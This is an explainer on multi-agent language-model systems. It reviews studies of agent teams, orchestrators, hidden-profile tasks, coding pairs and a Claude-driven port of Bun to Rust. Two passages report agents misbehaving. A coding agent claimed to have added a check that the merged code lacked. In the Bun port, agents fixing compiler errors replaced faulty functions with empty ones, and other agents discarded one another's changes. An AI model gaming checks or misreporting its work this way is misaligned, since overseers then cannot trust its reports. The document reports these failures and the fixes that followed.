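In a vote or a debate, every agent attempts the whole question. Agents can also divide it, so that one reads CorpX's accounts while another reads the slide deck. Each starts with an empty context window and can skip text that only the other needs. Working at the same time also makes them faster. If three searches take 10 minutes each and combining the results takes 2, three agents finish in 12 minutes, while one agent needs about half an hour.

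The drawback of dividing a job is that each agent sees only its own material and whatever the others pass on. Suppose a job has three parts that must all be right, and a different agent does each part, getting it right 95 percent of the time. The job then succeeds 86 percent of the time, the same as with a single agent equally good at every part. But if each agent's report also leaves out something essential 5 percent of the time, the success rate falls to 74 percent. A single agent has no reports to write, though its accuracy may drop as its context fills up.

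ChatDev and MetaGPT, two simulated software companies from 2023, divided work among agents by job title. Each agent had a narrower assignment, but the agents mostly worked in a fixed order, so little of the work ran in parallel. Neither project showed which jobs are worth dividing.

### Five designs on six kinds of work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, three agents work without communicating, and the software joins their outputs end to end. In the decentralized design, three agents debate for three rounds. In the centralized design, an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds. The hybrid design adds some messages between the workers to the centralized design.

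Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first version of their paper, from December 2025, covered four benchmarks. The April 2026 revision added two more, but one of the models was no longer available for those. In total, they tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark. The table gives average success rates in percent. Three of the figures for independent agents are approximate because they are calculated from the relative changes reported in the paper.

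| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
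| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Debate scored 66.4 percent on Workbench and 34.7 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly better than the single agent on both. Every team did much better than the single agent on Finance-Agent and much worse on PlanCraft, where the best team, the hybrid, scored 34.6 percent.

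The transcripts suggest why. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into a two-by-three grid and crafted the wall. With an orchestrator, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting. An agent can't place the blocks until it knows the recipe, or craft the wall until the blocks are in place, so dividing the work saved no time and added messages.

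On a finance question, a single agent searched for news about a merger, looked briefly at the company's official filings, and then spent turns three to seven following one lead after another. The orchestrator gave regulation and news to one worker, the filings to a second, and the effect on operations to a third. Each worker could begin without the others' findings, and the orchestrator could combine their three short reports.

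Kim and colleagues tried to capture this difference in a complexity score between 0 and 1, and suggested that teams help on tasks that score below about 0.40. But Finance-Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost the most, scores 0.419, so the score hardly separates the two. It also depends partly on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so it can't independently predict whether a team will help. Reading a few transcripts of a single agent at work is a better way to find out which steps depend on earlier ones.

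### The extra turns that teams take

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. Independent agents took 11.4 turns (58 percent more), debaters 26.1 (263 percent more), an orchestrated team 27.7 (285 percent more) and a hybrid team 44.3 (515 percent more). Kim and colleagues call this increase overhead. The percentages come from turns, although they describe overhead as a count of messages. Independent agents exchange no messages, so their 58 percent is only the extra work of three agents.

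Kim and colleagues appear to have given their designs different budgets, although they say the budgets were the same. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while three workers could take 45 (three steps each in each of five rounds). The single agent and the orchestrated team also had nearly equal average success rates, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team would have used about three times as many tokens.

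The losses on PlanCraft are therefore more striking, because the teams did worse despite doing more work. The gain on Finance-Agent is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the extra turns. A fairer baseline would be a single agent given about 28 turns and told to make the same three searches in succession.

### Whether a strong single agent rules out a team

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

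0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect becomes negative when z exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. The explanation they offer is plausible. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, but a team still has to spend turns on coordination.

The threshold is much less certain than the formula makes it look. The 95 percent interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the second number fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below the average to two thirds above it. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark are not independent. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value of the effect behind the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.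 The p-value for the finding that teams do worse on tasks with many tools rose from 0.002 to 0.205.

They nevertheless call this saturation effect their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remained significant after the correction. But that result is the score's direct effect, which is positive. It shows that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents, not that teams lose their advantage on those tasks.

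The full formula explains about 37 percent of the variation among configurations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler formula, with only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full formula picked the best of the five designs for 87 percent of left-out configurations from the same benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be the best design for each of three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

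The same three models do fit the broader pattern. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent alone and 48 percent in its best team, while one Gemini model rose from 36 to 50 percent and the other from 34 to 48 percent. Kim and colleagues report that the 45 percent rule matched 94 percent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

However, each of those combinations was tested on only 20 tasks per design, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Small samples can also make the rule look better than it is. If a single agent gets lucky on its 20 tasks, its score will be high and teams will seem to do worse, even if they are equally good. Debate raised the score slightly on Workbench, even though one agent already scored 63 percent there, and an orchestrator lowered it on Terminal-Bench, even though one agent scored only 34 percent. A builder can use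 45 percent as a warning to test the single agent carefully first, but that number alone is not enough reason to reject a team.

### What "17 times the errors" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debaters 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. A single agent in their study fails on about 53 percent of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would fail less than twice as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent.

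The figures are estimates of how much extra work arises when coordination goes wrong, based on the tokens in execution transcripts. Kim and colleagues measure task failure separately, by dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the average success rates, this ratio is 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for orchestrated teams.

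The 17.2 is hard to interpret even as an estimate of extra work. Independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. They also give each design a single amplification figure for all six benchmarks, so the figure can't explain why a design worked on one task and failed on another. In the fitted formula, amplification had no significant direct effect on success (p = 0.658).

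The independent design's low scores are also not evidence against sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. The design's software joined three outputs without comparing them, so one wrong output could spoil the result even if the other two were right.

Later work also has to credit these figures correctly. Kim and colleagues take their categories of failure from an earlier study by Cemri and others, but the amplification figures are their own. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that multi-agent systems lower performance by 39 to 70 percent, and cites a paper on pre-training by Su and others as the source. That range matches the losses of Kim and colleagues' four teams on PlanCraft, the benchmark least suited to teams.

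### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In the studies above, a single agent could have found everything the team found. In other cases, the evidence is already divided, for example because two departments aren't allowed to open each other's files or the documents don't fit into one context window.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a minimal example. Three agents each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1 that a coin toss has decided, and the question is whether the sum of the three is odd or even. An agent that knows one bit can only guess. So can an agent that knows two, because the third can still change the answer. With all three bits, the answer is certain. If Y is the answer and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the bits,

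I(Y; X₁) = I(Y; X₁, X₂) = 0, but I(Y; X₁, X₂, X₃) = 1 bit.

If the agents vote without talking, each vote is no better than a random guess. If two of them send their bits to the third, the third will always be right. The data-processing argument against teams doesn't cover this case. The example also shows why it is risky to tell agents to report only what seems relevant. None of the bits is informative on its own, so each agent could reasonably decide that it had nothing to report.

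Psychologists have studied a less abstract version since the 1980s. In a hidden-profile task, everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong choice, and each member also knows a few facts that the others lack. The group can identify the right choice only by combining what its members know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spend much more of their discussion on facts that everyone knows than on facts that only one member knows, and that they are much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all have all the facts.

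A test of this kind is valid only if the missing facts make it hard. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) therefore compares two scores before any discussion. An agent with all the facts should be right at least 80 percent of the time; otherwise the task itself is too hard. An agent with only its own share should be right at most 20 percent of the time, or it hardly needs the others' facts. HiddenBench, by Li, Naito and Shirado, contains 65 such tasks. According to *Consilience*, groups of language models fail on them in many of the same ways as human groups.

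Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a hidden-profile test with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each question asked the agents to choose among four candidates using ten criteria. All five saw the four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of the six that favoured the right candidate. These are the results on 200 questions.

| Procedure | Right answers (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all ten criteria | 92.5 | 777 |
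| Debate with messages about other questions | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Debate on split evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Vote of five on split evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 on split evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |

Voting becomes less accurate as more agents vote because most of them choose the decoy answer. Debate beats a vote that uses nearly as many tokens by 17 points. This gain may not come from communication, because random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and the agents also did better when the software replaced messages from other agents with messages about different questions.

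The transcripts show that this odd result arose because the real messages mostly confirmed the agents' mistakes, while the irrelevant ones led agents to change their answers and left them close to guessing. Agents chose the decoy in 79 percent of their first answers. When an agent and its four colleagues had all chosen the decoy, the agent changed its answer only 4 percent of the time in the real debate, compared with 63 percent when the messages were irrelevant.

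The agents also failed to share what only they knew. All five mentioned both of their private criteria on only 6 percent of questions. A smaller test on 50 questions used DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons at length before answering. It scored 100 percent with all the evidence and 0 percent when the evidence was split among agents. About 94 percent of its output was private reasoning rather than messages to the other agents.

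These are small models on an artificial task, and stronger models may share more. But the gap between 18 and 92 percent shows that a builder should try to combine the evidence before asking agents to discuss it. If the software can copy every agent's facts word for word into one list, a single model can answer from that list. If confidentiality rules this out, each agent can at least list its facts before it gives an opinion, so that it doesn't select only the facts that support its first answer.

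### Coding agents as peers

Agents that write software together also have to share what only they know, because each one changes its own copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues built 652 tasks from 12 real software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each must add a different feature. The features are compatible, but their reference solutions change overlapping code in 77 percent of the tasks. The agents can message each other at any time. At the end, software merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent adds both features alone.

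Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents both succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent using the same model. Each agent in a pair could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take at least as many actions as an agent working alone. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, because pairs and single agents both solve almost all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest.

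In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each new agent adds a feature, part of that drop may come simply from needing more features to work. If two features both work 68.6 percent of the time and features succeed independently, three would all work 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The actual success rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

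Khatua and colleagues found that agents did not succeed significantly more often when they could message each other. The agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, which reduced the number of conflicts when the software merged their changes. They were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines but bad at agreeing what the code should do. One pair divided the lines without trouble but never discussed which values their functions should use, so the merged program failed its tests.

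In another case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The agent's partner had relied on the report and couldn't see the agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42 percent to agents that ignored what a partner had clearly told them, 32 percent to broken promises and 26 percent to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

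Merges conflicted 29 percent of the time when an agent had sent a plan in its first turn, and 52 percent when none had. Messages with file names and line numbers were also more common in attempts without conflicts. This doesn't prove that planning prevents conflicts, since some tasks may be easier to plan than others, but the pattern held in seven of eight difficulty groups.

Much of the trouble comes from agents working on separate copies of the code, and a builder can change that. Agents can merge their work after each step instead of once at the end, and run both sets of tests each time. Instead of describing a new function, an agent can paste its first line into a message, so that its partner has the exact name and inputs to build on. If two features change the same function, it is simpler to give both to one agent.

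### Asking before a message moves on

In a pipeline, an agent that receives an incomplete message often guesses what is missing. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the messages between agents in 824 execution logs and sorted the errors into four types.

| Error | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 29.1 | "$412 million", without the fiscal year |
| Unclear reference | 27.3 | "Revenue" means the whole group to one agent and the parent company to another |
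| Wrong content | 36.8 | $437 million, labelled as an audited figure |
| Unsuitable agent | 6.8 | An agent set up to summarize text receives a calculation |

They then trained a separate model, AgentAsk, to read each message before the next agent acts on it. AgentAsk decides whether to ask a question, which agent should answer it and how to phrase it. It was first trained to imitate a stronger model's decisions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when a question left nothing more to clarify and when the team completed the task, and penalized it if it had to ask again about the same message.

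On five benchmarks, AgentAsk raised accuracy by up to 4.69 percent and added less than 10 percent to time and cost. The comparison was with the same team without AgentAsk, so it doesn't show that the team does better than one agent. It does suggest that a builder who already needs a team can make it more accurate by checking messages, with little added time or cost.

Among the coding agents, attempts with conflicts contained more questions relative to plans than attempts without them. This is compatible with the AgentAsk result because AgentAsk asks its question before the receiving agent continues, while the coding agents could keep working without an answer. A builder can get some of AgentAsk's benefit without training a model by having software reject any report that lacks a required field, such as the period, the currency or the page number.

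Neither method will reliably detect an omission that leaves no visible gap, like the $437 million missing from the worker's report in the first CorpX example. The form therefore needs a required field for any figure that conflicts with the main one, where the worker writes "none found" if there isn't one.

### Questions to ask before dividing a job

If all the material fits into one context window, one agent should try the whole job first, with the same tools and as many turns as the team would have. A builder should then read the failed attempts. If the agent ran out of turns or skipped documents, it may benefit from help with the search, but if it read everything and drew the wrong conclusion, several agents with less material each will probably do no better.

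Work can be divided among parallel workers if someone could write every assignment before any of it begins. This was possible in the finance example, where each worker could start without the others' results, but not in PlanCraft, where each step depended on the previous one. Many jobs have both kinds of steps, and only the independent ones are worth assigning to parallel workers. If 20 minutes of a 30-minute job have to happen in order, the job will take at least 20 minutes, however many workers are added.

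Dividing a job makes more sense when each worker can report its findings briefly. A figure, its source and any conflicting evidence, for example, take a few lines. If the next agent needs most of what the worker read, it might as well read the documents itself. The builder can test this by giving a single model only the workers' reports and checking how often it reaches the same answer as it does with the full material.

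Whether a job can be divided depends partly on whether two agents will change the same thing. Research agents can read the same page without harm, but if two coding agents edit the same function, each agent's change may work only without the other's. A job with this kind of overlap needs an owner for every shared part and a test of the combined result.

For the CorpX question, the accounts and the slide deck would probably fit into one window, so a single agent should read both. If CorpX had 200 subsidiaries and the task were to check each one's revenue, a separate worker could read each set of accounts and return the revenue figure, the period it covers and the page it appears on. One agent would still need to see all the accounts to handle sales between subsidiaries, because the same sale can appear as revenue in one company's accounts and as a cost in another's.

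## Putting one model in charge of others

When a job is divided among models, something has to assign the parts. In 2023, HuggingGPT used ChatGPT to plan the work and choose the models. Newer orchestrators also check the workers' results and can change the plan partway through.

### One task from plan to answer

Suppose an orchestrator has to find CorpX's revenue for fiscal year 2025 and explain any disagreement between the company's documents. It starts by writing a plan. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAO, a system whose planner breaks a question into sub-questions. For each one, the planner records which kind of agent should answer, which other answers that agent needs first, and what a complete answer would contain. For CorpX, workers can look up the revenue in the accounts and in the slide deck at the same time, but they can compare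 the two figures only after finding both.

Ordinary software should check the plan before any worker starts. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the software checks that the sub-tasks cover the whole task and don't wait for one another in a circle. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) points out that without such a check, a faulty plan fails only after the workers have done part of it.

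Each worker also needs a model and tools. VMAO's workers use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 checks their answers. Each kind of worker has its own tools, from a single tool for running Python to 24 tools for an agent that reasons across several kinds of source. Better instructions can't make up for a missing tool. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in Slack, a workplace chat program.

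When an answer arrives, VMAO's verifier scores its completeness from 0 to 1, lists missing points and contradictions, and recommends accepting the answer, trying again or escalating the problem. In the CorpX job, both workers give complete answers, but their figures conflict, so the orchestrator adds a sub-question about whether CorpX bought or sold a business during the year. If a worker finds that a subsidiary earned $25 million in the months before CorpX bought it, a calculator can confirm that this accounts for the whole difference.

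A retry is more likely to help if the new request explains what went wrong. The replanning prompt in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) includes the failed plan and the context of the failure. Retrying an action, such as sending a message, takes more care than repeating a search, because a worker that seemed to fail may already have completed the action. *Work Agents* (2026) therefore requires the agent to inspect the current state before retrying.

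A new finding can also invalidate an earlier check. If another document gives the subsidiary's earlier revenue as $20 million, the orchestrator has to decide which source to trust and then repeat the comparison. VMAO reuses answers that its verifier has marked complete, which saves tokens but could preserve an explanation based on an outdated figure.

In one of VMAO's examples, the user asked why service quality had declined and how this had affected profit. After the first round, the verifier accepted two of five answers. The system retried the other three and added two sub-questions, after which six of seven answers were complete. This exceeded the 80 percent threshold, so VMAO wrote its final answer, although the sub-question about customer feedback still scored only 0.45. The threshold counts all sub-questions equally, so the one left incomplete could be the most important.

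Combining the answers can lose information as well. When VMAO has ten or more results, or more than 15,000 characters of them, it first summarizes the results from each kind of agent and then combines the summaries. If one kind of agent read CorpX's accounts and another read its slide deck, the model that writes the final answer may never see the two figures side by side. The orchestrator should therefore pass on conflicting figures separately, word for word.

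### A poor brief and a good one

Anthropic's lead model originally gave workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now recommends telling each worker its objective, the output format, the tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of its task.

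A poor brief for the worker with CorpX's slide deck would be:

> Research CorpX's revenue.

A better one would be:

> Find the total revenue that CorpX's investor slide deck gives for fiscal year 2025. Read only the deck, because another worker has the audited accounts. Return the figure, its currency, the period and subsidiaries it covers, and the page number. Copy the sentence or table row it comes from. List any other revenue figure for the same year, or write "none found". Do not decide which figure is right. If you can't find the figure in ten tool calls, report where you looked.

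With the poor brief, the worker might read the same accounts as the other worker or return the previous year's revenue. It might also find both figures, choose one and not mention the other. The better brief leaves that choice to the orchestrator, which will have evidence from both workers.

The brief must also fit the size of the job. Anthropic prompts its lead model to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten workers only for complex research.

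A medical study suggests that the instructions given to agents can matter more than how many agents there are. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested how well models find warning signs in descriptions of patients. Several agents given simple questions did not always do better than a single model given a prompt based on clinical guidelines. For every model tested, several agents with guideline-based prompts had the highest F1 score.

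### What workers leave out of their reports

An orchestrator that reads only a worker's summary never sees the pages the worker skipped, the searches that returned nothing or the qualifications it left out. A worker that reports "none found" may have read the whole slide deck or stopped at page three. The orchestrator can't tell which unless the worker also lists what it read.

Anthropic suggests that workers save their full output as files and send the lead model only a reference to them. This preserves the original wording and saves tokens, because the lead model doesn't have to copy long reports. But an agent will see the omitted figure only if it opens the file.

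Checking only the reports has the same limitation. VMAO's verifier reads the sub-question, the worker's answer and any earlier answers it depends on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can confirm a claim has a source but not that the claim is true, and that it may accept a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the orchestrator instead sends out a verifier that runs its own searches before the job ends. For CorpX, that verifier could open the deck and find the $437 million even if the first worker had left it out.

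### Anthropic's research system

In the version of its system that Anthropic tested in 2025, the lead model was Claude Opus 4 and the workers used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The lead model saves its plan outside its context window, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It starts three to five workers at once, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report with their sources.

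This team scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, but if the maximum is 100, the single agent can't have scored more than about 53. One task was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

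Anthropic ran this test internally and did not give the single agent and the team equal token budgets. Anthropic says that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as one agent. The company thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

That view rests partly on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variance in performance on that test, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95 percent. But the 90.2 percent came from a different test, and a correlation can't show how a single agent would do with more tokens. The comparison lacks a baseline of one Opus 4 agent with about four times its usual token budget. That agent would have to save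 notes because its context window would fill up, but it could work through the companies one at a time.

Early versions of the system started 50 workers for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and the workers distracted one another with updates. Human testers also noticed that the system chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers, so Anthropic added instructions on judging sources. Running several workers and tools at once cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent. But the lead model waits for each group of workers to finish, so it can't redirect a worker that is doing the wrong task, and one slow worker can delay the rest of the work.

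### Does checking and replanning pay?

Zhang and colleagues compared VMAO with a single agent and with a fixed pipeline on 25 market-research questions. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Completeness | Source quality | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 |
| Fixed pipeline | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 |
| VMAO | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 |

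VMAO's lead was largest on open-ended questions about strategy, where completeness rose from 2.8 with one agent to 4.3, though there were only five such questions. On questions about a company's performance, completeness rose from 3.4 to 4.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a planner is more likely to overlook something in an open-ended question, so there is more for a later check to catch.

The grading probably favours VMAO. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the workers' answers for completeness and sources during the job, then graded the final answers on the same criteria. VMAO, unlike the other two systems, could therefore revise its work to suit its grader. Human experts reviewed the grades but changed fewer than 15 percent of them, usually by half a point.

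VMAO also used 8.5 times as many tokens as the single agent, so the results can't separate the benefit of its loop from the benefit of using more tokens. A fairer test would let one agent keep working from the verifier's list of gaps until it had used 850,000 tokens, and then have a different model grade both answers.

VMAO stopped working on more than three quarters of its questions because it had reached its limit on rounds or tokens, or because another round had brought little improvement. Most of its corrections retried incomplete sub-questions instead of adding new ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that failed tools and poor search results cause more gaps than poor planning does. But under their replanning prompt, VMAO must retry every incomplete sub-question and adds new ones only in some cases, so retries would be common even if many plans were poor.

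### Eighty clinical tasks at once

*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestration on batches of 5 to 80 short, unrelated tasks. The models had to find medical abstracts, extract details from hospital notes and calculate drug doses. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch at once, with every tool and up to ten turns per task. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool and merged the replies.

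As batches grew from 5 to 80 tasks, the orchestrated system's accuracy fell from 90.6 to 65.3 percent, and the single agent's fell from 73.1 to 16.6 percent. These figures combine four models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, all small or old by 2026. GPT-4.1-mini scored 96 percent in both designs with 5 tasks, but with 80 it scored 91.4 percent under an orchestrator and 33.9 percent as a single agent.

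The single agent was also far more expensive with large batches, because a model reads its whole context again on every turn. If each of N tasks adds L tokens to the context and takes one turn, a single agent reads

L + 2L + … + NL = LN(N + 1)/2

tokens, while separate workers read only NL. Going from 5 to 80 tasks therefore multiplies the single agent's reading by 216 and the workers' by 16. GPT-4.1-mini's actual token use rose from 25,000 to 3.9 million as a single agent, a factor of 156, and from 3,700 to 60,000 with workers, a factor of 16.

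The comparison was unfair to the single agent, since nobody needs to put 80 unrelated tasks into one context window. An ordinary program could call the same model once per task, each time with an empty context, and put the answers in a list. Klang and colleagues don't describe testing this. Their results are good evidence for keeping unrelated tasks apart, but they don't show that a model has to dispatch them.

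An ordinary program might even do better than their orchestrator. A worker with one task has no information about how many others are running, so its accuracy shouldn't depend on the size of the batch. The orchestrated system may therefore have lost its 25 points when the orchestrator sent out the tasks or merged the replies. The required output format also caused some of the single agent's failures. Every answer had to be in a valid JSON file, a structured format that programs can read, and many large batches with Llama and Qwen didn't produce one.

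Other medical results are less favourable to teams. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a benchmark on which general-purpose clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and gained 0.5 to 8.9 percent in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

### Training a model to direct others

The orchestrators described so far follow prompts that people wrote. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model to direct larger ones. Their Conductor has 7 billion parameters and directs models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

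For each problem, the Conductor writes up to five steps as three lists: the subtasks, the worker for each subtask, and the earlier results that each worker may read. On a programming problem, for example, it asked one model to develop an algorithm and another to write it in Python. The second model could read the first one's answer.

During training, the software carries out each workflow and gives it a reward. A workflow earns 0 if the software can't read the lists, 0.5 if the lists are valid but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The Conductor writes several workflows for the same problem, and the training method, GRPO, gives each one an advantage of

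A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is its own reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If four workflows earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the Conductor more likely to write workflows like the one that succeeded and less likely to write unreadable ones. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

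The Conductor averaged 77.27 percent across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, compared with 74.78 percent for GPT-5, the best single worker. About one point of that 2.5-point lead needs no teamwork, because sending each benchmark's questions to the worker that scored highest on that benchmark would have averaged about 75.8 percent.

In a controlled test on three benchmarks outside the training data, the Conductor had a much larger lead, scoring 61.93 percent against 52.34 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best worker. But the test limited how much the models could reason, and they all did worse. GPT-5 solved 47 percent of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 91 percent with its full reasoning budget. With full budgets, the Conductor's lead on the same three benchmarks falls from 9.6 points to about 4.3. A team seems to help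 more when each call has less room to reason, as in the equal-budget comparisons of single models and teams.

In other tests, the Conductor beat single workers that revised their answers up to five times, as well as four existing methods for combining or choosing models. It averaged three steps, so the gain does not come just from making more calls. However, none of these baselines took a majority vote over samples from the best worker.

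Training also seems to have improved the instructions the Conductor gives its workers. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to choose each worker about as often as the 7-billion-parameter one did, but it scored lower on programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions.

The standard Conductor writes the whole workflow before any worker starts, so it can't replan. Another version can read the result and either return it or write a new workflow. This raised the average on the three benchmarks from 61.93 to 63.00 percent and took fewer than twice as many calls. Puppeteer, another trained orchestrator from 2025, chooses the next agent one step at a time, so it can use earlier results in each choice.

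The Chinese company Moonshot works on a much larger scale. Zhang cites company reports that the agent swarm in Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 steps, and the one in K2.6 up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. These figures don't show that 300 workers get better results than 30. No one has independently confirmed how Moonshot trained these systems. As of May 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it trains the models behind Codex and Claude Code to coordinate.

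### Which worker earned the reward?

Orchestrators are hard to train because a team makes many decisions but usually gets only one reward. Suppose four workers investigate CorpX's revenue and the final answer is right. If all four get equal credit, training also rewards any worker that found nothing and the orchestrator's decision to start it.

One alternative is to assign credit by rerunning the job without a particular worker. But if two workers found the note about the subsidiary, the team still succeeds when either one is removed. Neither gets credit, even though the team would have failed with both removed.

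The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this problem by adding the workers in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the result. The two workers then get half the credit each. The method requires comparing 16 possible teams for four workers and more than a million for 20. Each team may also need several runs, because the models' answers vary.

The decision to start a worker is particularly hard to judge, because the record of a successful job doesn't show whether the job would have succeeded without that worker. The Conductor's training avoids some of these problems by leaving the workers unchanged and trying several workflows on the same problem. But it still gives one reward to the whole workflow, so a good brief counts as a failure if the workflow fails for another reason.

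Among 84 works, Zhang found only one that explicitly estimates how the outcome would change without a particular message. Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. The version of the Conductor that can either return an answer or write another workflow comes close to doing so, but its training rewards only the final result.

### The port of Bun

A software project from May 2026 shows what an experienced engineer can do with many agents and a good set of tests. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated it in 11 days into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, so his account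 isn't independent.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tested the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. At times, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel in groups of four, with one writing or fixing code, two reviewing it and one applying the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

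About 50 programmed loops, which Claude wrote and edited at Sumner's request, set the order of these steps. Sumner monitored the results, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the loop instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the full translation, for example, copies of Claude began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four separate copies of the code. Later, agents assigned to fix compiler errors replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

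The project already had a large set of tests written in TypeScript, which could run on both versions of Bun. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and the new version later passed on all six platforms. The tests gave the agents a list of problems to fix and a way to tell when they had finished.

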